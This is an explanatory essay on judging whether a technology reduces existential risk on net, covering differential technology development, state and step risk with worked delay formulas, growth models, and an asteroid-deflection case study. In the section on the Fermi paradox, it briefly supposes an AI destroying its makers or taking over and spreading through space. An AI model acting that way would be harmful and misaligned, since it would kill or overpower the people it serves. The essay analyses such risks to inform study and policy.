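# How to judge whether a technology reduces or adds existential risk on net

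## The question and the idea of differential technology development

A spacecraft that can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth can also push a harmless asteroid onto one. Many technologies promoted as protection against human extinction can similarly add to the danger. Someone may misuse them, a rival may react to them dangerously, or the research may bring a worse technology closer. Such a technology reduces existential risk on net if, counting all of these effects, the total risk is lower with it than without it.

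Existential risk is the chance of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classifies risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Existential risks affect everyone and allow no recovery. A world war with conventional weapons would be horrible, but it would not qualify because humanity could eventually rebuild. Nobody can manage existential risks by trial and error, so people have to rely on estimates instead of experience. Before the first atomic explosion, some people feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because he judges risk by the probability people can assign with the knowledge they have at the time. A judgment about whether a technology adds or reduces existential risk also depends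 on current knowledge, and may change as that knowledge does.

"Dual use" usually describes technologies with both civilian and military applications. NNCTA, a network that assesses critical technologies for the United States, uses the term this way when it discusses export controls. In the study of existential risk, the relevant distinction is between protective and harmful uses. An asteroid tug is dual use in this sense, even if no military ever uses it, because it could push an asteroid toward Earth as well as away from it.

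A spillover occurs when work on one technology helps the development of another, more dangerous one. It can happen even if nobody misuses anything. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and instead produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. That virus does not affect humans, but a similar change might well make human smallpox deadlier, and the work soon appeared in the open literature.

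### Where the idea comes from

Bostrom's 2002 paper also first stated the idea he called differential technological development. Bostrom is pessimistic about bans because somebody will probably build any technology that is feasible and commercially attractive, and for something like a self-replicating nanorobot "even a single breach could be terminal". He argues that people can still influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order, so they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology, this means doing more work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as much as possible.

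In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as a door lock is worth having even though a determined burglar can get past it. Public opposition also seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without any outright ban.

The paper's list of technologies to promote included superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom wanted it to come early because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and because it would speed up nanotechnology so much that less time would pass between the first dangerous nanorobots and adequate defences against them. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped the attackers more than the defenders. The list also included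 surveillance, though Bostrom conceded in a footnote that dictators could use it and that "unmixed blessings are hard to come by". Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and doubts that many people today would call work on superintelligence protective. He suggests that views changed because people were worrying in public about nanotechnology in 2002 and later worried about AI. If he is right, attempts to classify technologies as protective or dangerous may be unreliable, because they depend partly on what people are worried about at the time.

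Bostrom returned to the idea in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Differential technological development*, an online introduction to the subject, collects the main passages. The book discusses the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, unless research effectively stops. Bostrom replies that even if this is true, it matters when a technology "is developed, by whom, and in what context".

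The definition in current use comes from Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), whose paper *Differential technology development* calls for "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". The shorter name is now standard, but the idea is the same. Bostrom's wording suggests sorting technologies into good and bad ones. The newer wording applies only when one technology affects another, so it can't be used to judge a technology on its own. In a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*, co-author Anders Sandberg suggests that if vaccines had come before long sea voyages, they could have prevented the pandemics that devastated the New World. Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that it is sometimes possible to change the order of technologies on purpose.

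They have also become more modest about the principle. The 2023 revision of their paper presents it as one way to generate options for addressing a specific risk, and people should then examine those options more broadly. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version, replaces the old name with the one in its title.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, extends the idea beyond technology. It uses "differential progress" to mean favouring risk-reducing developments of any kind, which might include the spread of democracy, over risk-increasing ones. It also warns that slowing down a technology that carries a tiny risk and would make many living people much better off could reduce risk and still be a bad thing to do. Judging a technology's net effect on existential risk therefore doesn't settle whether the technology is worth having.

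### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. For example, carbon capture equipment reduces a coal power station's emissions while the station continues to burn coal. A defensive technology protects people without changing the dangerous technology. Sandberg's example is the seat belt. A substitute technology provides similar benefits with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace the power station.

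The borders between these categories are not sharp. Sandberg groups crumple zones with seat belts, as additions that leave the basic technology of the car unchanged, but a crumple zone is part of the car's body and could also be called a safety technology. The exact label matters little, but the distinction is useful because it draws attention to how the protection is supposed to work, and so to how it could fail. A safety technology does not protect against machines whose owners decline to install it. A defence has to reach the people who need it, and a substitute has to be attractive enough that users give up the old technology instead of running both.

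Judging whether a technology is protective in the first place is harder. Some well-informed people have told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are "obviously" defensive, because they would help humans keep up with AI. Others have told him they are "obviously" offensive, because a company or government could use them to dominate people. People also disagree about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Some see it as a remedy for global warming, but Bostrom warned in 2019 against forms that would let one person alter the climate drastically, and the climate scientist Alan Robock has pointed to possible disruption of the Indian monsoon. Even vaccines, which Nielsen thinks are clearly protective overall, can help an attacker who vaccinates his own side before releasing a disease.

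### Three different questions

People who disagree about a protective technology are often answering different questions. One is whether the world is safer with the technology than without it. Another is whether it is better to get the technology earlier or later, which matters even to someone who is certain it will arrive. A funder faces the even narrower question of whether one more project or grant helps, given what others are already doing.

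A technology can reduce existential risk on net while work that speeds it up adds risk. Suppose a method for designing vaccines quickly also makes it somewhat easier to design dangerous viruses. (All figures here are invented.) Without the method, the chance that an engineered virus causes an existential catastrophe this century is 3 in 100. If the method arrives today, the chance is 2.5 in 100. If it arrives in ten years, when every company that sells made-to-order DNA will be screening its orders, the chance is 2 in 100. The method reduces risk on either date, but reduces it more if it arrives later. Now suppose twenty laboratories are already working on the method, and a foundation is considering funding another, which would only make the method arrive a month sooner. If the difference of half a percentage point builds up evenly over the ten years, the grant would add about 0.004 percentage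 points of risk. The same money might reduce risk if it were spent on screening.

If the completion conjecture is right, a world permanently without the technology is not an option. Whether the world is better off with the technology may then be the least useful thing to know, though it is what advocates mostly argue about. Sandberg's survey of past bans gives some support both for and against the conjecture. States agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them on a battlefield, and human cloning for reproduction has stayed off the market, mainly because few people want it. But Sandberg found no ban that was completely effective, and expects bans to fail for technologies that are cheap, easy to hide and in demand.

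Formal models differ on whether it is safer to develop a technology sooner or later. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), going slowly lets people learn whether a technology is harmful while it is still small, and gives them time to build institutions or technical remedies. The model allows harms to become harder to repair as the technology spreads, which strengthens the case for restraint. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows how restraint can backfire. In its simulations, when safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main version of the model, a ceiling on risk raises the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points compared with developing AI at full speed. Weak research forces development to slow down more, and a lower monthly risk can add up to a larger total over many more months. The comparison also depends on how one scales the dangers, so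 the size of the effect is less reliable than the mechanism.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a case for speed using a simple model in which large organisations have the newest capabilities and small ones get them T years later. If capabilities grow at a rate g per year, the large organisations are ahead by a factor of (1 + g)^T, which rises with g. The model treats the capabilities of large organisations as protection and those of small ones as the threat, so faster science improves the ratio of defence to offence. This holds even if science is far more likely to yield offensive technology than defensive technology, which would lower the ratio at every growth rate, but the ratio would still rise with g. It also holds if AI immediately gives small groups some, but not all, of the newest capabilities. However, the model leaves out attackers that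 do not lag behind, such as a leading state with a weapons programme. A better ratio also does not necessarily mean lower risk, since offensive capabilities grow as well.

Waiting adds risk of its own, because some risks accumulate for as long as the world stays vulnerable, while others occur once, during a transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses this distinction to argue for a limited delay. Another year of AI safety work may be worth the wait, but if that work has diminishing returns, each further year will eventually remove less risk than it adds, because another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, could arrive in the meantime.

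Bostrom imagines a technology that brings a small benefit to its inventors and their country and a larger harm to everyone. A fairly altruistic scientist might still build it, reasoning that others will cause the harm anyway, so one may as well collect the benefit. This reasoning works only if the project doesn't affect when the harm comes or how bad it is, and researchers on an ambitious project usually intend to change something. Bostrom also observes that scientists say "someone else will do it anyway" when a government wants to cut their funding, but almost never when it offers them more.

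The number of funders also affects whether a harmful project gets funded. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten foundations independently consider a harmful project and each has a one in ten chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that it becomes a blessing when the project is good, since only one funder needs to see its value. A funder cannot tell which situation it is in, so being the only one willing to pay is at least a reason to ask why the others declined.

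### Why a list of pros and cons is not enough

Whether one of these technologies reduces existential risk on net depends partly on when its effects occur, so counting the ways it adds and reduces risk is not enough. A technology might help people both build nanorobots and defend against them, but if attacks become possible five years before a defence, the world has to survive those five years without that defence.

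The entries also concern different risks. Bostrom argued in 2002 that early superintelligence would lower the danger from nanotechnology but bring forward the danger from AI. We can't tell whether that reduces risk on net without estimating the size of each danger. Familiar substitutes involve similar trade-offs on a smaller scale. *The low‐carbon risk society* describes twelve trade-offs each for solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-efficient renovation. Some create a different risk for the same people, and others move risk to somebody else. These trade-offs don't make solar power a mistake, and Sandberg treats it as a fairly obvious example of a good technology. But a technology that reduces one risk may not reduce risk overall.

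Finally, the size of an entry can depend on how other people respond, which inventors are badly placed to predict. Sandberg recalls that when Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, was asked whether it would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. People also make the opposite mistake. In the 1960s Soviet officials told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it to design the stealth bomber.

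## How to add up the effects: baselines, timing and a worked example

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk that matter in deciding how long to wait. State risk accumulates while the world stays vulnerable, whereas the world takes a step risk once, during a transition, however long it waited beforehand. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of state risk, because unless somebody can deflect them, the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. The usual example of a step risk is the arrival of superintelligence.

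Some human-made risks are state risks. Nuclear arsenals, for example, could be used in a catastrophic war in any year. The EA Forum is therefore too quick to infer that most existential risk lies in transitions from the premise that natural risks are typically state risks, while human-made risks, which are much larger, go with transitions. Natural risks are very small. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the chance of human extinction from natural events is below one in 870,000 per year. Any danger in waiting therefore comes mostly from things people have already built.

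### When a delay pays

Suppose the world runs a state risk of r per year until a dangerous technology arrives, and then a step risk of s when it does. If people delay the arrival by D years, the chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is

exp(−rD) × (1 − s(D))

The first factor is the chance of getting through D years of state risk, which is close to 1 − rD for small risks. The second factor, s(D), is the chance of getting through the transition. It depends on the delay because people may use the extra years to prepare.

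A longer delay improves the odds as long as s falls by more than r(1 − s) per year. The logarithm of the product is −rD + ln(1 − s), so each extra year of delay subtracts r and adds the yearly fall in s divided by (1 − s). The delay helps while the gain exceeds the loss, and multiplying both by (1 − s) gives the rule. The factor (1 − s) appears because a catastrophe during the wait matters only if the world would otherwise have survived the transition.

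Suppose r is 0.1 percent a year and s is 10 percent. Without a delay, the chance of survival is 90 percent. A ten-year delay multiplies that chance by exp(−0.01), or about 0.990, so the chance of surviving the transition has to rise to 0.900/0.990, or about 90.9 percent, to compensate. The delay therefore reduces total risk only if it lowers s below about 9.1 percent. The 10 percent is invented for illustration. The 0.1 percent is an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use for the present day, but nobody has measured it.

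How easy it is to remove less than a tenth of the step risk in ten years depends heavily on r, as the table shows for the same starting point of 10 percent.

| State risk per year | A ten-year delay pays if step risk falls below |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 870,000 | 9.999% |
| 0.05% | 9.55% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.5% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

If the state risk is above about 1.05 percent a year, a ten-year delay can't pay even if it removes the step risk entirely.

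So people who agree about the dangers of AI can still disagree about delaying it if they disagree about what else might go wrong in the meantime. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, Bostrom judged the state risk before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. The guide also reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them, so at least one step between a star's formation and such a civilisation must be extraordinarily hard. If that step is still ahead of us, something stops civilisations like ours from spreading. It probably isn't AI that takes over and spreads through space, because we would see that too. The lack of any such sign would then point to some other danger, perhaps one that comes before AI, in which case r would be higher than it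 looks.

I would be wary of giving this argument much weight in a calculation. The guide's readers pointed out that the hard step may be the origin of life, which is already behind us, and that an AI could destroy its makers without ever leaving their planet. The argument is a reason to be less certain about r, but it doesn't provide a value for it.

If preparation has diminishing returns, there is a best length of delay. Suppose (again with invented figures) that no preparation can remove half of the 10 percent step risk, and that work during the delay reduces the other half at a rate of a tenth of what remains per year. With r at 0.1 percent, the best delay is about 17 years, which raises the chance of survival from 90 to 92.5 percent. A delay of more than about 54 years is worse than no delay.

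Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 because it thinks people can't prevent it but can slow it down until the world is ready. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, which is only an assumption here, this would be the ten-year delay in the table. Someone who accepts the 10 percent and wants to reject the proposal on grounds of existential risk would then have to argue that r is well above 0.1 percent, that ten years of preparation would achieve very little, or that enforcing the delay would itself be dangerous.

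The formula also assumes that the state risk ends once the transition is over. Some people expect a safe superintelligence to deal with nearly every other global risk. But Sandberg warns in *Differential technology development* that some risks may be too much even for superintelligence, and that it may introduce new ones. If a yearly risk of q remains after the transition, each year of waiting adds only r − q to the risk. Over any fixed period, waiting then improves the odds of survival only if s falls by more than (r − q)(1 − s) per year. If the new technology leaves all the old dangers in place, waiting does not lower the chance of survival.

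The passage of time does not by itself lower s, and s could even rise. Bostrom argues that with more computing power, developers need less understanding to build a powerful AI, the transition is likely to go faster, and small projects that care less about safety have a better chance of succeeding. If AI research paused while chips kept improving, developers might resume in a more dangerous position than before.

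### The net-effect sum

A protective technology does more than change dates. Its net effect on existential risk is

risk averted in use − misuse and accidents − cost of bringing a dangerous technology nearer ± strategic responses

where each term is a difference from the baseline, and a positive total means less risk.

The delay rule also applies to bringing a dangerous technology nearer, because hastening is a negative delay. Each year of hastening lowers the chance of survival by the yearly fall in s, minus r(1 − s). If s is 10 percent and falling by 0.3 percentage points a year, and r is 0.1 percent, the loss is 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 percentage points per year of hastening. If s is falling by only 0.05 points a year, the result is −0.04, so hastening slightly reduces the risk. People who think safety research is making no progress, or that the present is very dangerous, should therefore worry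 less about spillovers than people who think a few more years would make the technology much safer.

In the earlier example, a method for designing vaccines quickly would lower the risk from engineered viruses by half a percentage point if it arrived today. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this is the net effect of 0.8 points of risk averted by the vaccines and 0.3 points added by people who use the method to design viruses. Suppose also that building the method requires an advance in AI that brings dangerous AI nearer, and that laboratories run riskier experiments because they trust the vaccines to protect them.

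| Effect, in percentage points | Dangerous AI comes six months sooner | Dangerous AI comes two years sooner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk averted in use | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| Misuse and accidents | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Dangerous AI brought nearer | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| Riskier experiments | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Net reduction in risk | +0.20 | −0.12 |

The vaccines are identical in both columns, so an expert on vaccines could get every biological figure right and still get the answer wrong.

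The project may also fail. The protection from vaccines and the risks from misuse and riskier experiments all depend on the method working, but the advance in AI may come early and remain even if the project fails. In the six-month case, a working method reduces risk by 0.3 points before counting the spillover, and the spillover adds about 0.1 points whether or not the method works. If the chance of finishing is one half, the expected benefit falls from 0.2 points to about 0.05. If the chance is below about 35 percent, the project adds risk, even though the finished method would reduce it.

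Adding percentage points like this is an approximation, with only a small error for risks of a few percent. When risks are large, one should multiply the chances of surviving each of them instead, because humanity can only go extinct once. A more serious problem is that the terms can affect each other. A technology that halves the state risk from 0.1 to 0.05 percent a year makes the world safer directly, but it also makes waiting less risky, so the ten-year delay of AI now reduces total risk if s drops below 9.55 percent. The value of a better defence against pandemics therefore depends partly on whether anybody intends to use the extra time it allows.

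### What would have happened otherwise

People often get the baseline wrong by taking it to be the world as it is now. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the movement against nuclear power as an example. Its members weren't campaigning for coal, but the economy kept growing, so delaying nuclear power led people to burn more coal instead of using less electricity. *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that US regulation of nuclear power probably slowed economic growth over the next 45 years, but that other industries kept innovating and those years were hardly catastrophic. Both essays can be right, because giving up a technology can do real harm without leading to disaster. How much harm it does depends on what people do instead.

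A fair baseline should also include the risks created by holding the technology back. The second essay quotes Nora Belrose's worry that the global government needed to enforce a ban on advanced AI would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

The baseline should also be the same for every term. Suppose a laboratory wants to publish a method that protects against one disease but makes another easier to engineer, and a rival would otherwise publish the same method within a year. Publishing now brings both the protection and the risk of misuse forward by a year, so the laboratory can claim one year of the benefit and has to accept one year of the harm. Its director would be mixing baselines if she counted all the lives the method will save but dismissed the misuse because the rival would have published anyway. Mixing baselines can make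 almost any project look good or bad, depending on which baseline is used for the benefits and which for the harms.

Usually nobody knows when the rival would have published. It may be enough to do the sum twice, once assuming the rival is one year behind and once assuming ten. If the answer has the same sign both times, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If the sign changes, finding out how far behind the rival is will probably be more useful than refining the other figures.

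### Whether anyone can change the order

According to the technological completion conjecture, humanity will get every important capability sooner or later. If that is true, choosing a baseline is simpler, because the baseline for any technology is the same technology at a later date. Some people go further and conclude that trying to steer technological development is futile.

The conjecture has some historical support. Charles Babbage imagined a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it. Sandberg argues that what matters is whether a civilisation could build something if it, or some small group within it, wanted to. This is his answer to the pedantic objection that a finite universe has no room for every possible machine.

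But the completion conjecture puts no limit on how long a technology takes to arrive. Babbage's machine took about 170 years, and in the sums above a difference of two years changed the answer. Technologies can also sit unused long after they become possible, as semaphore signalling did, until somebody invests in them. Many develop slowly and independently, so their order of arrival is partly an accident. Sandberg imagines a history in which space rockets came before nuclear weapons, and people had perhaps settled other worlds before they could destroy this one. That history is speculative, but the conjecture doesn't rule it out.

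Past bans teach us more about how to delay a technology than about how to prevent one. A ban works better when demand is low, the equipment is large and visible, and there is a single point of enforcement. In 2006 the United States stopped banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Determined gamblers could get round this, but no large online gambling industry aimed at Americans developed. The US attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s had no single point of enforcement, because anyone could copy the code. Nuclear weapons fall between these two cases. Governments failed to keep the general principles secret, but they could restrict the materials and key components. Sandberg thinks that political pressure has done more than law to limit the number of nuclear states.

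A ban can look successful even if the technology would have failed without it. A 1977 convention prohibits hostile uses of weather modification, and no one has a militarily useful weather weapon today. But the cloud seeding that the United States tried during the Vietnam War was unreliable, so there may never have been much to ban. The convention deserves credit only if, in the baseline without it, someone would have made the weapons work.

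Bans can also hold back legitimate researchers more than criminals. Prohibition of recreational drugs drastically reduced scientific research on them, while criminals went on inventing new compounds and new ways to make them. Researchers usually work in the open, for institutions that obey the law, so a ban affects them first. If the same happened with a dangerous biological technique, people working on defences might stop before attackers did.

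The best-known examples of deliberate acceleration are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which probably brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by at least a decade. They are poor models for most purposes, since each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and was driven by an arms race. Solar power is a better model. Its supporters wanted a substitute for fossil fuels, at first because those would run out and later because of pollution and climate change, and they kept investing while solar was still uncompetitive. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total volume shipped. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, would cut the price to about 11 percent of its starting level. Cheaper modules sell better, which brings the next doubling sooner.

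Solar power shows that people can deliberately advance a technology, but they may not be able to do so with every protective technology. Solar modules are standardised goods that millions of people want to buy, unlike systems for screening DNA orders. Sandberg expects acceleration to work best where a technical core already exists and researchers have neglected the subject, because early work in a new field tends to yield a lot for little money.

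Another objection is that some safeguards may be impossible to develop until the dangerous technology exists. It is hard to make a specific vaccine without having the virus, and safety researchers may be unable to find the faults of an AI system that nobody has built. In such cases s(D) stays flat during the delay, and waiting only adds state risk. This can happen, but it is unclear how often, and some safeguards can be developed in advance. Cryptographers are already developing encryption that can withstand powerful quantum computers, because they know what such machines would be able to break, and protective masks work against viruses that don't exist yet. Other safeguards require only an early, weak version of the dangerous technology. That would be an argument for reaching the weak version and then slowing down, since s falls fastest at that stage.

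Inventing a defense at the same time as the weapon it counters isn't safe either, because the defense can be harder to deploy. For example, a vaccine has to reach billions of people, while an attacker has to release a virus only once.

### The case for speeding everything up

The analysis so far has changed the timing of one technology and kept the rest on schedule. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider what happens if all technology speeds up together, and conclude that this will usually lower existential risk.

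In their basic model the yearly risk, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. Cumulative risk, X, is the yearly risk added up over all future time, and the chance that a catastrophe never happens is exp(−X). One can also add up the risk level by level:

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed of progress, so the faster the world moves through a given level, the less risk it runs there. Faster progress may bring a more dangerous period sooner, raising yearly risk, but it also ends that period sooner. If X is finite, speeding up lowers it. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary speedup makes no difference. Stopping progress forever makes X infinite, because any constant risk adds up without limit. Going back to the world of 1924 wouldn't help much either, even if that world was safer, because humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the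 twentieth century again.

All this leaves open why the yearly risk should ever fall. Their answer is that safety is a luxury. Poor societies want more consumption and accept the risks that come with it. As people get richer, another increase in consumption means less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Risk first rises with wealth and then falls, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes an earlier version of the argument, in which a rich enough society will "pivot to safety". In the newer model it falls fast enough for lasting survival only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly as people get richer. (In technical terms, the parameter γ, which measures this decline, must be greater than 1. The authors use 1.5.)

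They also give a worked example in which the yearly risk is 0.1 percent now and rises for about 25 years before it falls, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology skips ten years of risk, totaling about 1.1 percent, and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 percent is not a forecast. The example applies the state-risk half of the delay formula in reverse and includes no step risk to offset the gain.

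That omission matters a great deal, because when the risk comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them, the effect of speed depends on whether experiments are more dangerous when they happen close together. If each experiment always carries the same risk, like a turn at Russian roulette, speed makes no difference. If doing two at once is more than twice as dangerous as doing one, going faster increases the risk, unless society responds with enough extra safety. In their model that response is cheap, because one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. This is reasonable for monitoring waste water for new diseases, but less so for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself.

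In a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation but a much weaker one against delaying one technology by ten years, which adds about one percentage point of risk if the state risk is 0.1 percent a year.

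The result also requires everything that affects risk to speed up in proportion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. Suppose that technology makes the world more dangerous, while safety policies improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances. Let the yearly risk be A × (1 + t)^−2, where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. (The exponents 0.5 and 1.5 are illustrative.) Safety policies may behave somewhat like this when institutions take a fixed number of years to write treaties or train inspectors. A government that fears its rivals may also keep building dangerous weapons however rich its citizens become.

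The model also depends on technology continuing to advance. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes a pessimistic alternative in which the exponential progress of recent centuries is an anomaly and levels off as bottlenecks outnumber innovations. If progress levelled off at a dangerous stage, speeding up beforehand would only get humanity stuck there sooner.

The authors do not present their result as an argument against regulation, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation forward. A funder who pays for one technology also rarely speeds up everything in proportion. For a particular technology, the growth model therefore gives a reason to take state risk seriously but little more. Whether the project lowers risk on net still depends on which things it speeds up and which it does not.

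### Questions to ask about a technology

To fill in the sum for a particular technology, one has to answer seven questions.

1. Which risk is it meant to reduce, how large is that risk, and is it a state risk or a step risk?
2. What would happen without it? If the judgment concerns a single project, who else would do the work, and how much later?
3. Who could misuse it, and what accidents could it cause?
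4. What happens if the work stops halfway? An unfinished project may already have produced its spillovers, or a tool that is good enough for an attacker and not yet good enough for a defender.
5. Which more dangerous technologies does the work help, by how many years does it bring them nearer, and does it make them more dangerous when they arrive?
6. How will rivals and users change their behaviour because the technology exists, or because they expect it to?
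7. Who gains power from it? A technology can work exactly as its inventors hoped and still let one government or company dominate everyone else. If that domination became permanent, it could destroy humanity's potential without killing anyone.

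## Asteroid deflection: when the cure can cause the disease

Asteroids are a convenient first case because astronomers can count them and calculate their paths, so we know roughly how large the natural risk is. We know much less about the risk that deflection technology would be misused. In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that it would be dangerous to build deflection equipment before finding an asteroid that needed deflecting, because the same equipment could steer a harmless asteroid into Earth. This became known as the deflection dilemma. The best-developed reply is *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, by Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises charitable donors.

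### The argument for waiting

Sagan and Ostro estimate that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, wreck agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. Impacts that disrupt civilisation happen once every few hundred thousand years on average, so the chance of one in the next century is one in a few thousand. An impact that killed 1.5 billion people once every 500,000 years would average 3,000 deaths a year, while smoking was killing about 3 million people a year at the time. Most people would survive such an impact, so the risk of extinction is smaller still.

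Their second premise is that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. They had in mind a series of nuclear explosions just above the asteroid's surface, each of 20 megatons or less, because a single large shove might break it apart. Engineers would check the orbit after each explosion. Steering an asteroid into Earth this way is harder than steering it away, but they thought the difference in effort was less than "orders-of-magnitude". For example, they and two colleagues calculated that in 2070 about 60 megatons, or three of the largest explosions in their scheme, would be enough to put the asteroid 1991 OA on a collision course. They knew of no other way for a few nuclear weapons to destroy global civilisation.

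The third premise is that humanity will have plenty of warning. A good survey of the sky would probably find a dangerous asteroid many decades or even centuries before it hit, so humanity loses almost nothing by waiting to build a deflector until one is found. Later engineers would probably also have cheaper and safer methods.

Finally, they argue that somebody might well misuse a deflector. In 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of what his own people needed to survive, so they say we can't assume leaders will always be sane. They also mention religious fanatics and careless technicians. They don't estimate the probability of misuse, but say it is probably much higher than that of a natural impact. According to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits*, Sagan reasoned that people would need a deflector in only about one 50-year period in 10,000, and that misuse was almost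 certainly more likely than that. In the magazine's view, fear of nuclear war influenced this judgment.

Suppose a deflector always works, and nobody could build one in time after discovering a dangerous asteroid. Having one ready would remove a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century, and would be worthwhile if the chance of someone using it to cause an equally bad impact were lower than that. But if there is enough warning to build one after the discovery, building it early removes almost no risk, because the later one would deflect the asteroid anyway. Even a very small chance of misuse then outweighs the benefit. The case against building one early therefore depends more on long warning times than on a high estimate of misuse.

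Long-period comets are the main exception. They come from far beyond the planets and give only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might make up as much as a quarter of the serious danger, but they still opposed building a defence, which they considered unaffordable and riskier than the comets. They hoped instead that detectors far from the Sun would eventually provide a longer warning.

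### Would anyone use an asteroid as a weapon?

Founders Pledge objects that asteroids make bad weapons, though it doesn't dispute that impacts are rare or that warnings are long. A defender succeeds if the asteroid goes anywhere except Earth, while an attacker has to hit one small target across an enormous distance. That may require precise tracking and repeated course corrections that a defender could do without. The 60-megaton figure for 1991 OA is the energy an attacker would need to push the asteroid, and it doesn't account for the accuracy required.

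The only real test of deflection so far supports this objection. On 26 September 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA's Asteroid-Smashing DART Mission Changed a Space Rock's Orbit Around the Sun* (2026) reports that the crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about half an hour. It also changed the pair's path around the Sun, which National Geographic's *In a first, NASA changed an asteroid’s orbit around the sun* describes as an accident. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, this changed each lap of about two years by a tenth of a second and 720 metres. After 30 years, the pair would be roughly 30 kilometres ahead of where it would otherwise have been, a small shift compared with Earth's width of nearly 13,000 kilometres. A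 heavier spacecraft or a smaller asteroid would give a larger shift, but DART was far from able to aim a large asteroid at a target.

The results were also hard to predict. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached the pair in late 2026, and *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the crash had flattened one whole side of Dimorphos into a crater and left the asteroid tumbling wildly, with hundreds of previously unknown boulders orbiting the pair. Scientists had debated whether there would be a crater at all. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for an attacker than for a defender, who can tolerate a large error as long as the asteroid misses Earth. But Hera's purpose is to make deflection more predictable, which would also make it easier for an attacker to aim an asteroid.

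A second objection is that the defender can deflect the asteroid again. This works only if the defender also has a deflector and enough time to use it, so if only one country has a deflector, nobody else can undo its attack. If several countries have them, most attacks would probably fail, but more people might try. Sagan and Ostro considered spreading the technology among many nations so that attacks could be countered, but called the idea "wildly unrealistic". An attacker might also break the asteroid into pieces on its way to Earth, which Founders Pledge concedes could make a second deflection harder.

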